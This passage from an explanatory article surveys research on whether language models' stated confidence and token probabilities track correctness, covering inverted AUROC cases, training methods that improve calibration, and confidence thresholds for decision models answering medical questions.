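With 70 exceptions, there are 80 right answers and 120 wrong ones, which make 9,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 30 × 50 = 1,500 pairs, and the two are tied in 30 × 70 + 50 × 50 = 4,600. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,500 + 2,300) / 9,600, or about 0.40. Average confidence is 0.65 for right answers and 0.73 for wrong ones.

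Every row uses the same model with different questions. The model's confidence is inverted when exceptions make up more than half of the questions it answers confidently, compared with a tenth in ordinary use. A test mostly about people whose birthplaces break the surname pattern could cause this. The result would hold for those questions, but it wouldn't be a reason to distrust the model's confidence on ordinary ones.

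### Three texts that defy a stereotype

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested six models on questions of this kind. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had written short answers to an exam question about happiness. The models had to match each answer to a writer's age and gender and state their confidence. The 17-year-old had written the most formal and hedged answer, while the 45-year-old had written about season tickets for ice hockey.

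| Model | Accuracy without context | Average stated confidence | Correlation between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67.7 | +0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 88.3 | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 62.4 | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73.3 | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 84.6 | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88.0 | +0.015 |

The last two columns combine four versions of the task, some of which included the source of the texts or a reminder that writers adapt to their readers. Random matching would be right a third of the time. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o stated higher confidence when they were wrong, though the correlations imply average differences of only about 2 to 5 points. Without context, GPT-4o attributed the 17-year-old's answer to one of the adults in 34 of 42 sessions, possibly because it associates formal writing with age.

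Lee chose texts that contradict this association, so the study can't show how often models make such mistakes with ordinary writing. Asking about the same three texts hundreds of times still gives a sample of only three texts. One text can produce a negative correlation between confidence and accuracy if the model is most confident about it and usually gets it wrong.

Lee, an independent researcher and the study's only author, also calculated the correlations as if the three matches in a session were independent. One wrong match makes at least one other wrong, so the results are probably less statistically significant than reported. Lee did not test how well people do on the task. The signed originals have since been lost, so the ages cannot be checked. Lee presents the work as a case study of a mechanism, not an estimate of how common it is.

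### Questions that invite invention

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports a much stronger inversion. In four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36. Their stated confidence was moderate on facts they had learned and highest on plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name.

The result again depends heavily on the choice of questions. Half of the 200 questions in Mason and Anand's main test were designed to make the models fabricate something, a far larger share than most users would ask. The other half had known answers. The test also counted a refusal as right when a question had no answer. If the AUROC calculation did the same, a model that sensibly refused such a question and reported low confidence would have lowered its AUROC.

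Token probabilities from the same models were more useful. Mason and Anand measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. Lower entropy went with right answers overall (AUROC 0.757), but the models produced invented references with lower entropy than real ones. Mason and Anand suggest that a model can easily fill in a familiar citation format but has more difficulty retrieving the details of a real reference.

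### Token probabilities in editing and classification

Confident answers were also wrong slightly more often in a test of automatic post-editing, in which a model corrects machine translations. For *Confident but Wrong* (2026), Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B on professional corrections of English literature translated into Sinhala. They compared each token the model wrote with the original translation and the professional's version.

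| Model's edits | Share of all tokens | Probability above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.2% | 54.8% |
| Unnecessary | 5.2% | 59.4% |

By these figures, about 82% of the edits with a probability above 0.9 were unnecessary, compared with 80% of the other edits, so the confident edits were worse in both number and rate. But the model made only about 250 correct edits, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance. On two other sets of translations, correct edits had a higher average probability than unnecessary ones (0.95 compared with 0.90, and 0.84 compared with 0.77).

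The labels are also uncertain, because about half of the professionals' changes in the literature set were purely stylistic. A different editor might have made some of the edits that counted as unnecessary. Wijesiri and colleagues suspect that the inconsistent corrections gave the model no stable rule to learn. They got better translations by penalising all edits equally than by relaxing the penalty where the model was confident.

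Confident errors can cluster in particular kinds of question. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another when the sentences contain particles such as the Japanese words for "only" or "even". Three models together gave 572 wrong answers a probability above 0.95. More than 60% of these errors involved presuppositions (things a sentence takes for granted) or similar-looking sentences where one didn't follow from the other.

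Sentences that look similar often follow from each other, so a model that relies on similarity could be confidently wrong about the exceptions. The test doesn't establish that the models used this shortcut, but it suggests that confidence can be useful across a whole test and still mislead on the hardest kinds of question in it.

### Weaker models with higher confidence

Whether more confident models are more often correct is a different question from whether one model's more confident answers are more often correct. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) examined both questions with 12 models that are now old. It used 655 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and two rewordings of each, for a total of 1,965. For each question, the models divided 100% of their confidence among the four options.

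Average confidence was slightly higher for right answers (76.1%) than for wrong ones (74.4%). Four models were more confident when wrong: Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Llama OpenBio and GPT-3.5. Their differences were all below 2 percentage points, and only Qwen2-7B's was statistically significant, though the test treated three wordings of the same question as separate evidence.

Across models, the correlation between accuracy and confidence in right answers was −0.40. These five models show the pattern and its exceptions:

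| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8% | 58.6% | 56.5% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 50.6% | 85.5% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

Omar and colleagues report a P value of 0.001 for the correlation. That value is consistent with a calculation that used 60 points, one for each of twelve models in each of five specialties, but the five points for a model are not independent. With one point per model, the published averages give a correlation of −0.43. Twelve unrelated pairs of numbers would give a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in six. The study is therefore only weak evidence that less accurate models are generally more confident.

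Combining answers from different models can make wrong answers appear more confident than right ones, even if each model is more confident when right. This happened with GPT-4o and Mixtral. Their combined answers averaged about 73% confidence when right and 75% when wrong, because Mixtral made more of the errors and stated higher confidence whether it was right or wrong. A system that always chose the more confident of the two models' answers would tend to choose the weaker model's. For someone using either model alone, higher confidence would still be a slight reason to prefer an answer.

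### When the most probable translation was blank

The oldest of these findings comes from machine translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) asked which output a translation model gave the highest probability. Translation systems can't check every possible sentence, so they normally use beam search, which may miss the most probable one.

Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a program that finds the translation a model considers most probable. Every added token lowers the probability of the whole text, so the program could discard a partial translation once it became less probable than the most probable complete translation found so far. They used it to translate 2,169 sentences from English into German.

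For 51.8% of the sentences, the translation that the model rated most probable was blank. Beam search, the usual method, scored 30.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1. Beam search gave good translations partly because it failed to find the most probable ones.

The problem was mainly caused by length. Suppose a model gives a blank translation a probability of 0.001. A good translation with 20 tokens at 0.8 each has a probability of about 0.012, so it is more probable than the blank. With 40 such tokens, the probability is only about 0.00013, so the blank is more probable. In the experiment, the most probable translation was blank for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. When Stahlberg and Byrne made exact search match the length of the beam-search translation,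 both methods had a BLEU score of 37.0 on the subset they tested.

A model's most probable output can be a bad one even when its probabilities are correct. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) gives the example of 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The single most probable sequence is 100 heads, although a typical sequence has about 51. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida and Goyal, 2023) argues that a little repetitive noise in the training text can have a similar effect. If one training translation in a thousand is blank, the correct probability for a blank is 0.001, which can still be higher than the probability of any one good translation.

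Yoshida and Goyal found in *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) that the most probable outputs of LLaMA-7B, a general language model, could also be defective. They were often blank, especially for open-ended prompts. In instruction-tuned models, the most probable outputs were usually good when they weren't blank.

A blank translation with a probability of 0.001 is more probable than each of the many alternatives, but it is not a confident answer in the everyday sense. These results are a reason not to search for the most probable long text, but they don't show that a model's high-confidence answers to short questions are wrong more often than its other answers.

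### How common inversion is

One strongly inverted result came from a scoring error. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) reported an AUROC of 0.031 for DeepSeek-R1, which would mean that the model's confidence was almost always higher on wrong answers than on correct ones. But the model had declined to answer 71 of 72 free-text questions. The software recorded these refusals as answers to keep and bet on, and the grader marked them wrong.

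Cacioli withdrew the result and published a corrected analysis, *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026). Twenty models answered 452 two-option questions and then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. None showed a statistically reliable tendency to keep wrong answers more often than right ones. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew all six of its wrong answers, but it also withdrew 95% of its right ones, which made its choices useless as a filter. When asked whether to bet on each answer, it bet on five of the six wrong answers and only 39% of the right ones. That hints that it was more confident when it was wrong, but six errors are too few to establish this.

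Cacioli also examined the stated confidence of 33 models on MMLU exam questions. AUROC averaged 0.697 and ranged from 0.498 to 0.806. Gemma 3 1B had the lowest value, but it reported a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of the questions, so its confidence was uninformative rather than inverted. In older data covering 11 models and ten benchmarks, AUROC averaged 0.607 and ranged from 0.43 to 0.89, so for some combinations of model and benchmark, wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than correct ones.

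Other broad tests also suggest that confidence is more often weakly related to correctness than inversely related to it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) covers 16 combinations of reasoning models and question sets, with accuracies from 7% to 94%. In every combination, the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) tested models that had to extract answers from documents. Calibration was very poor, with an ECE of 0.49 to 0.72, but AUROC was still 0.65 to 0.81.

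When two answers are to the same question, the question's difficulty can't help show which is right, but confidence usually still helps a little. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, the gap between the top two token scores ranked a right answer above a wrong one 80.1% of the time when the two answers were to different questions and 58.3% of the time when they were to the same one.

Across broad benchmarks, it therefore appears uncommon for confident answers to be wrong more often than less confident ones. This is more likely when a familiar pattern suggests the wrong answer to most of the questions, as with texts chosen to defy a stereotype. Zenn and Geiping found a negative relation between confidence and correctness for base models on instruction-following tasks, which may be another example, since a natural continuation of the prompt can violate the instruction.

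Language models can favor probable text even when it is wrong. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 decoded sentences written in a simple letter-substitution cipher, it was right 51% of the time if the answer was a probable sentence and 13% if it was an improbable one. When the correct answer was a common sentence with a small change that made it less likely, the models tested wrote the common version more often than the correct one. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was better at such ciphers, but its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. These tests varied the probability of the right answer and did not measure the model's confidence in its own, so they support this explanation for confident errors but do not directly show that confident answers are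 wrong more often.

Faulty input can also produce confident errors. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) points out that a model extracting data from a scanned invoice may copy a misread character and give the wrong value a high probability. The model's confidence then reflects how clearly the scanned text supports the answer, and that text doesn't show the scanning error. Stated confidence still had an AUROC of 0.692 in the paper's extraction tests, so such errors weakened the ranking of correct answers above wrong ones but didn't reverse it.

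## How training changes confidence

Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the true frequencies in its training text. Much of post-training instead rewards the model based on the answer it chooses, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The simplest score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Take the earlier phrase that continues with "north" in 70% of passages and "south" in the rest. If the model chooses "north" with probability $q$, its expected reward is

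$$R(q) = 0.7\,q + 0.3\,(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4\,q$$

Log loss was lowest at $q = 0.7$, but this reward keeps rising until $q = 1$. A model trained for reward therefore does best by choosing "north" with complete certainty, although it will be wrong 30% of the time. Training would lead to the same certainty, but more slowly, if "north" were right only 51% of the time. Developers can keep the probability below 1 by adding a large enough penalty for moving away from the original model.

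Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, has a similar effect. Its loss keeps falling as the better response becomes more probable relative to the worse one, however wide the gap already is.

### Reward and likelihood compared

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gives the best-known early example of post-training making a model's confidence less reliable. On a subset of MMLU, the base model's probabilities for the options A to D closely matched its accuracy, but the post-trained model's probabilities matched much less closely. The two models did equally well on a separate collection of exams, so a general loss of ability probably doesn't explain the change. Post-training also greatly improved GPT-4's results on TruthfulQA, the questions about common misconceptions. OpenAI compared the models only before and after post-training,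 so its result can't show which step made the probabilities less accurate.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, directly compared three ways of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same examples from seven tasks. The methods were log loss on right answers, DPO, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. For questions with fixed options, they measured confidence as the chosen option's share of the probability. For other questions, they used the probability of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer.

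| Qwen3-4B, average of seven tasks | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Trained with log loss | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Trained with GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| Trained with DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The paper's abstract reports that GRPO and DPO degraded the model's confidence, but the only decline in these averages is DPO's lower AUROC. The original model had already been through reinforcement learning, so it was a poor choice for showing the harm. The experiment is better evidence that log loss can repair a model's probabilities, in line with what Nakkiran and colleagues found for Mistral. It doesn't show whether the repair extends to other tasks, because the test questions came from the same seven tasks as the training examples. DPO's lower AUROC may also be specific to this setup, since the "worse" response to maths and trivia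 questions was always blank.

Xie and colleagues also sorted the answers to each task into ten equal groups by confidence. On a set of common-sense questions, average confidence after GRPO rounded to 1.000 in nine of the ten groups, but accuracy in those nine ranged from 54% in the least confident to 98% in the most. Probabilities that look identical on a calibration chart can therefore rank answers well, a possibility that Müller and colleagues' charts did not rule out.

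On trivia questions, the GRPO model's confidence clustered near 0 and 1. In one group, its confidence averaged 0.011, although 44% of its answers were right. Reward training had made the model more certain of its judgments, including when it judged its own answers to be wrong.

Such extreme values make a threshold hard to use. Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased how often the original model searched only from 25% to 31%. For the model trained with log loss, the increase was from 2% to 84%, so an operator could choose how often it searched.

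### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

Developers can keep reinforcement learning and change the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state a confidence $q$ after each answer, and subtracted the squared error used in the Brier score:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

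$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $q = p$, so stating the true probability maximises the expected reward. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 when the model states a confidence of 0.7, but only 0.40 when it states 1. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the expected reward is also highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right.

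That second incentive depends on the form of the reward. The next table gives the expected reward for three versions when the stated confidence equals $p$:

| Chance of being right | Squared error only | Correctness and squared error | Correctness and log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With squared error alone, a model could get a higher reward for an absurd answer with 0% confidence than for a good guess. Adding a reward of 1 for correctness fixes this for squared error but not for log loss, where the absurd answer still scores higher than one with an even chance of being right. Log loss has no upper limit, so its penalty can outweigh any fixed reward for correctness if confidence is close enough to 0 or 1. Damani and colleagues prove that their result also holds for other bounded scoring rules.

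They called the method RLCR and tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, using HotpotQA questions from which they had removed some of the necessary information. They then tested the model on six other sets of questions:

| Stated confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
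| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR improved both measures with little loss of accuracy, but calibration was much worse on unfamiliar questions than on HotpotQA. The trained model also sometimes stated high confidence in contradictory answers. Asking the model trained only for correctness to first analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward, not the prompt.

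The correctness-only model's answer-token probabilities still gave some indication of which answers were wrong. Their average had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly above that of RLCR's stated confidence, but its ECE was 0.36. On the other datasets, the AUROC fell to 0.60.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can estimate its chance of success before it starts on a problem, or judge a particular answer once it has one. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, train a model to state both figures. Suppose it solves a problem in six of eight attempts. The target for the first figure is 0.75 in every attempt, while the target for the second is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other two. The reward for attempt $i$ is

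$$R_i = c_i + f_i + \bigl[1-(p_{\text{pre},i}-\bar c)^2\bigr] + \bigl[1-(p_{\text{post},i}-c_i)^2\bigr]$$

where $\bar c$ is the share of successful attempts and $f_i$ is 1 if the response has the required format. The researchers trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on maths problems and evaluated the second figure. Each cell below gives ECE, then AUROC:

| Model and test | Before this training | Correctness reward | CALIBER |
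|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, maths | 0.208, 0.644 | 0.211, 0.502 | 0.028, 0.806 |
| 7B, GPQA | 0.419, 0.584 | 0.609, 0.503 | 0.093, 0.585 |
| 30B, maths | 0.137, 0.609 | 0.162, 0.528 | 0.022, 0.797 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.248, 0.626 | 0.400, 0.503 | 0.025, 0.731 |

On GPQA's science questions, the smaller model's calibration error fell by more than three quarters, but its AUROC barely changed. It had learned to state lower confidence on these questions, which it mostly got wrong, without getting better at picking out the wrong answers. The larger model improved on both measures.

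A competing method, in which the model stated its confidence only before reasoning, gave an even clearer example. On the maths problems, the 30B model trained this way had an ECE of 0.023, almost the same as CALIBER's, so its confidence closely matched its accuracy on average. But its AUROC was 0.508, barely better than chance, which made its confidence nearly useless for deciding which answers to check.

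The maths results probably make the models look somewhat better than they are, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test problems to choose which version of each model to report. When they swapped the two targets, the smaller model's ECE on maths was slightly lower (0.024), but both models were worse calibrated on all three sets of unfamiliar questions. Matching each figure to its own target therefore seems to matter mainly on unfamiliar questions. On those questions, the smaller model raised its confidence after reasoning by an average of 5 points when its answer was right and lowered it by about 4 when it was wrong.

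### Rewarding disagreement among wrong answers

Yu and colleagues train the model so that agreement among its answers becomes a better signal of correctness, without asking it to state a confidence. If $a$ is the share of the other sampled answers that agree with a given answer, the model earns an extra reward of $a$ when that answer is right and $1-a$ when it is wrong. Repeating one wrong answer therefore earns less than giving several different wrong ones.

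This extra reward can't replace the reward for correctness. When Yu and colleagues used it alone, accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3%, since a model can earn it by giving many different wrong answers. Their full method, CSR, adds it to the correctness reward with a weight that rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. The two rewards can still conflict. If one of eight answers is right and the seven wrong ones all differ, the right answer earns 1, while each wrong one earns 0.8 at the start of training and 1.2 at the end. That may partly explain why Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 19% to 27% with CSR but to 31% with the correctness reward alone.

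These are averages over HotpotQA, which supplied the training questions, and three other sets. Each cell again gives ECE, then AUROC:

| Model | Original | Correctness reward | RLCR | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173, 0.747 | 0.186, 0.767 | 0.163, 0.702 | 0.108, 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.259, 0.788 | 0.258, 0.782 | 0.199, 0.703 | 0.111, 0.868 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201, 0.743 | 0.206, 0.748 | 0.184, 0.675 | 0.130, 0.805 |

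Yu and colleagues found that RLCR lowered both ECE and AUROC for all three models, whereas Damani and colleagues had found that it raised AUROC. Damani and colleagues compared stated confidence before and after training, but Yu and colleagues compared stated confidence after RLCR with the original model's semantic entropy over 16 answers. The lower AUROC therefore partly reflects a difference between two kinds of confidence. The comparison of CSR with the original models doesn't have this problem, because it used semantic entropy for both.

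CSR also seems to have reduced confident errors on questions outside its training set. For Qwen on TriviaQA, a confidence threshold that accepted 10% of the wrong answers also accepted about 70% of the correct ones. With every other method, a threshold that accepted the same share of wrong answers would have accepted fewer than 40% of the correct ones. However, the training set and TriviaQA both consist of short factual questions, so the improvement was shown only on new questions of a similar kind.

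### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

An improvement in ECE or AUROC doesn't show what a model has learned. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. A probe at the end of the network produced the prediction, and training adjusted both the probe and a small add-on to the model.

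For each question, the target was the probability that the original model gave to the right option. The researchers compared the predictions with this target and with the concentration of the model's answers:

$$\text{concentration} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. Concentration is 0 if all the options are equally probable and 1 if one has all the probability. Like semantic entropy, it doesn't depend on which answer is right:

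| Probabilities of four options | Accuracy on the question | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Right option 0.97, others 0.01 each | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| One wrong option 0.97, others 0.01 each | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| All options 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Before training, the confidence that the models stated as a written percentage had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the confidence measured by a probe had a correlation of 0.73 on the test topics. Some of that gain may come from the switch to a probe.

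On the medical test topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It predicted high accuracy for many questions on which it almost always chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was lower. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84).

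The arithmetic test, multiplication by one-digit numbers, was much closer to its training data, which included harder multiplication and easy addition and subtraction. When Yax and colleagues gave the arithmetic-trained models academic and medical questions, their predictions followed concentration more closely than accuracy. Models trained on academic or medical questions followed concentration on every test set.

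The same pattern appeared across 38,581 individual test questions. Predictions tended to be closer to accuracy when a question resembled the training questions and closer to concentration when it didn't. The models learned to follow concentration early in training. They learned their accuracy on particular training questions only later, and for academic and medical subjects that knowledge didn't extend to the test topics.

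Concentration is easy to compute from a model's final scores, so a probe at the end of the network might just be detecting that. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with the probe in the middle of the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55. Predictions on academic and medical questions still followed concentration, but the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared.

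Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to an outside observer learning how well someone does in a subject. That can't fully explain the arithmetic results, because knowing the average score for one-digit multiplication wouldn't help rank problems within that category. The models must have learned something about particular problems. Training might even have taught them some multiplication, since the target depends on which option is right.

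### Why confident errors may remain

If a model can rely only on concentration, it makes the same prediction for right and wrong answers that are equally concentrated. In that case, more training of this kind can't help it identify its confident errors, just as better calibration couldn't help identify people whose birthplaces didn't fit the surname pattern.

Tan and colleagues' probes separated many repeated errors from right answers, so a model's hidden states can contain useful information beyond concentration. Yax and colleagues' results suggest that training a model to predict its accuracy doesn't readily teach it to use such information on unfamiliar subjects. But they tested only multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning, and they didn't measure how many confident errors a threshold would catch.

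Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* that trained self-assessment transfers widely. They asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, asked whether the models knew the answers. A model received a reward of 2 if it said "Yes" and answered correctly, 0 if it said "Yes" and answered incorrectly, and 1 if it said "No", whether or not its answer was right. To train a model, they made many copies of it with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy, and moved the model towards the changes that scored well.

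After training, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters all had an AUROC of about 0.75, up from 0.601 for the 3-billion-parameter model. The training used only English trivia, but Park and colleagues also report gains on other question sets and in other languages. The training prompts hadn't allowed "I don't know" as an answer. When a prompt did allow it, the 3-billion-parameter model's choice to answer or decline matched what it knew 78% of the time, up from 60%.

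Their strongest claim of transfer concerns newly learned facts. They first taught the smallest model facts about fictional events, then trained it to assess its knowledge of ordinary trivia. They measured how well its "Yes" and "No" replies about the fictional facts separated right answers from wrong ones:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of "Yes" replies on questions the model gets right, and the false alarm rate is the share on questions it gets wrong. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each rate into a position on a normal curve, and $d'$ is the hit rate's position minus the false alarm rate's. If the rates are 70% and 30%, $d'$ is about 1.05, and if they are equal, it is 0. Training raised $d'$ from 0.20 to 0.65.

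But the share of replies that matched the model's knowledge fell from 53.9% to 49.0%. The model got 51.1% of the questions right, so saying "No" every time would have matched its knowledge 48.9% of the time. These figures suggest that it said "No" to nearly every question. If so, the higher $d'$ is based on very few "Yes" replies.

The other gains are more convincing, but they are compatible with what Yax and colleagues found. A model that had learned to report how concentrated its answers are could do better on new questions, languages and prompts, and still output "Yes" for its confident errors. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* also fits this reading. It describes training Llama-3.1-8B to choose between answering and delegating. The training also brought the model's stated confidence more closely in line with the uncertainty in its answer probabilities,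 but that does not necessarily make its confidence a better guide to whether its answers are correct.

Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by comparing right and wrong answers with equally concentrated probabilities, on subjects far from the training data. If the model's trained confidence were still higher for the right answers, the model would have learned something about its errors beyond how concentrated its probabilities are.

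## Confidence thresholds tested on medical questions

A hospital could set a confidence threshold of, for example, 0.90, accept a model's answers at or above it, and leave the other questions to staff. If the model were perfectly calibrated, at most 10% of the accepted answers would be wrong. With real models, the error rate can be much lower or higher. Several research groups measured it on medical questions in the autumn of 2026. Most of the models they tested were a new kind built for such decisions.

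### Models that choose instead of writing

A decision model reads a text, chooses among options the user supplies, and returns a probability for each, without writing any text itself. TypeSafe AI released the first well-known one, Jev, in September 2026 and called it a "System One model". In *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison prefers the plainer name "decision model" and explains that Jev can also answer yes-or-no questions and give ratings. Within a month, independent leaderboards listed more than 100 decision models, including some from OpenAI and Microsoft.

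TypeSafe trained Jev with a form of reinforcement learning meant to make its probabilities match how often it is right. Jev can still give a wrong option a high probability. TypeSafe's founder writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) that Jev "can't" hallucinate, but this is true only in the sense that it can't return an option that isn't on the list.

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, paid $0.08 for Jev to answer 2,823 medical questions, compared with $6.87 for GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. At Jev's price, a health system could run it on every message and record, so even a low error rate could mean many wrong answers that nobody checks.

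### One threshold, 13 models

Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, gave 13 decision models the same 1,273 exam questions, each with four options. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, the error rate ranged from 1.71% to 12.77%:

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Answers at 0.90 or above | Wrong among them | Error rate |
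|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 88.3% | 877 | 15 | 1.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 89.1% | 979 | 26 | 2.7% |
| Kev 4B | 67.7% | 199 | 6 | 3.0% |
| Mercury Decide | 85.2% | 1,042 | 77 | 7.4% |
| Solar Decide | 82.6% | 1,017 | 110 | 10.8% |
| Solar Decide Flash | 72.9% | 752 | 96 | 12.8% |

With Jev, the threshold accepts 69% of the answers and leaves 396 for a person to check. Jev made 149 errors in all, and 134 of them are among those 396, so about one in three of the answers the person checks needs correcting. The other 15 errors are among the accepted answers.

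With Solar Decide, the threshold would accept 80% of answers and leave 256 for staff to check, 140 fewer than with Jev. But the accepted answers would include 110 of Solar Decide's 221 errors, 95 more errors than staff would miss with Jev.

An operator could discover this difference only by marking the answers, because the accepted answers had nearly the same average probability, 0.982 for Jev and 0.979 for Solar Decide. Jev's probabilities rank the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.901 compared with 0.811 for Solar Decide, so the difference is not only a result of Jev being stricter. With a threshold of 0.80, Jev would accept 995 answers, nearly as many as Solar Decide at 0.90, and 29 of them would be wrong.

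Kev 4B was the least accurate of the 13 models, but its confidence rarely reached the 0.90 threshold, so few of its accepted answers were wrong. The other 84% of the questions would go to a person.

Freyer and colleagues also ran every model three times. Jev gave the same answer each time to 98% of the questions, but its probability for that answer was identical across runs for only 45%. The changes averaged about 0.01, which is small but matters near the threshold. An answer with a probability of 0.91 in one run and 0.89 in the next would pass the first time and go to a person the second. GPT-6 Luna and three other models returned identical probabilities in every run.

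### From exam questions to diagnostic cases

An error rate measured on exam questions may not hold for other medical questions. *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev and other models on questions from Spain's exam for specialist training and on written descriptions of patients, each with 5 to 18 possible diagnoses. The next table combines its results with those of Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, who used more general questions. "Accepted" means the answer had a probability of at least 0.90, and GPT-6 Sol's probabilities are the ones it gave when asked for them.

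| Questions | Jev, accepted | Jev, right among accepted | GPT-6 Sol, accepted | GPT-6 Sol, right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 172 rheumatology exam questions, in English | 76.7% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 100% |
| 1,373 general exam questions | 52.9% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 85.9% |
| 500 questions about research abstracts | 76.8% | 87.8% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| 52 rheumatology cases | 25.0% | 84.6% | 44.2% | 100% |
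| 915 hard diagnostic cases | 17.3% | 75.9% | 71.1% | 91.1% |

Jev's 84.6% on the rheumatology cases is 11 right answers out of 13, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 96%, so that result alone could be bad luck. The 915 diagnostic cases are better evidence, because about 158 of Jev's answers passed the threshold and roughly one in four of those was wrong. However, that set excludes cases that language models solved easily, and its wrong options come from reasoning models' mistakes, so ordinary cases would probably produce fewer confident errors.

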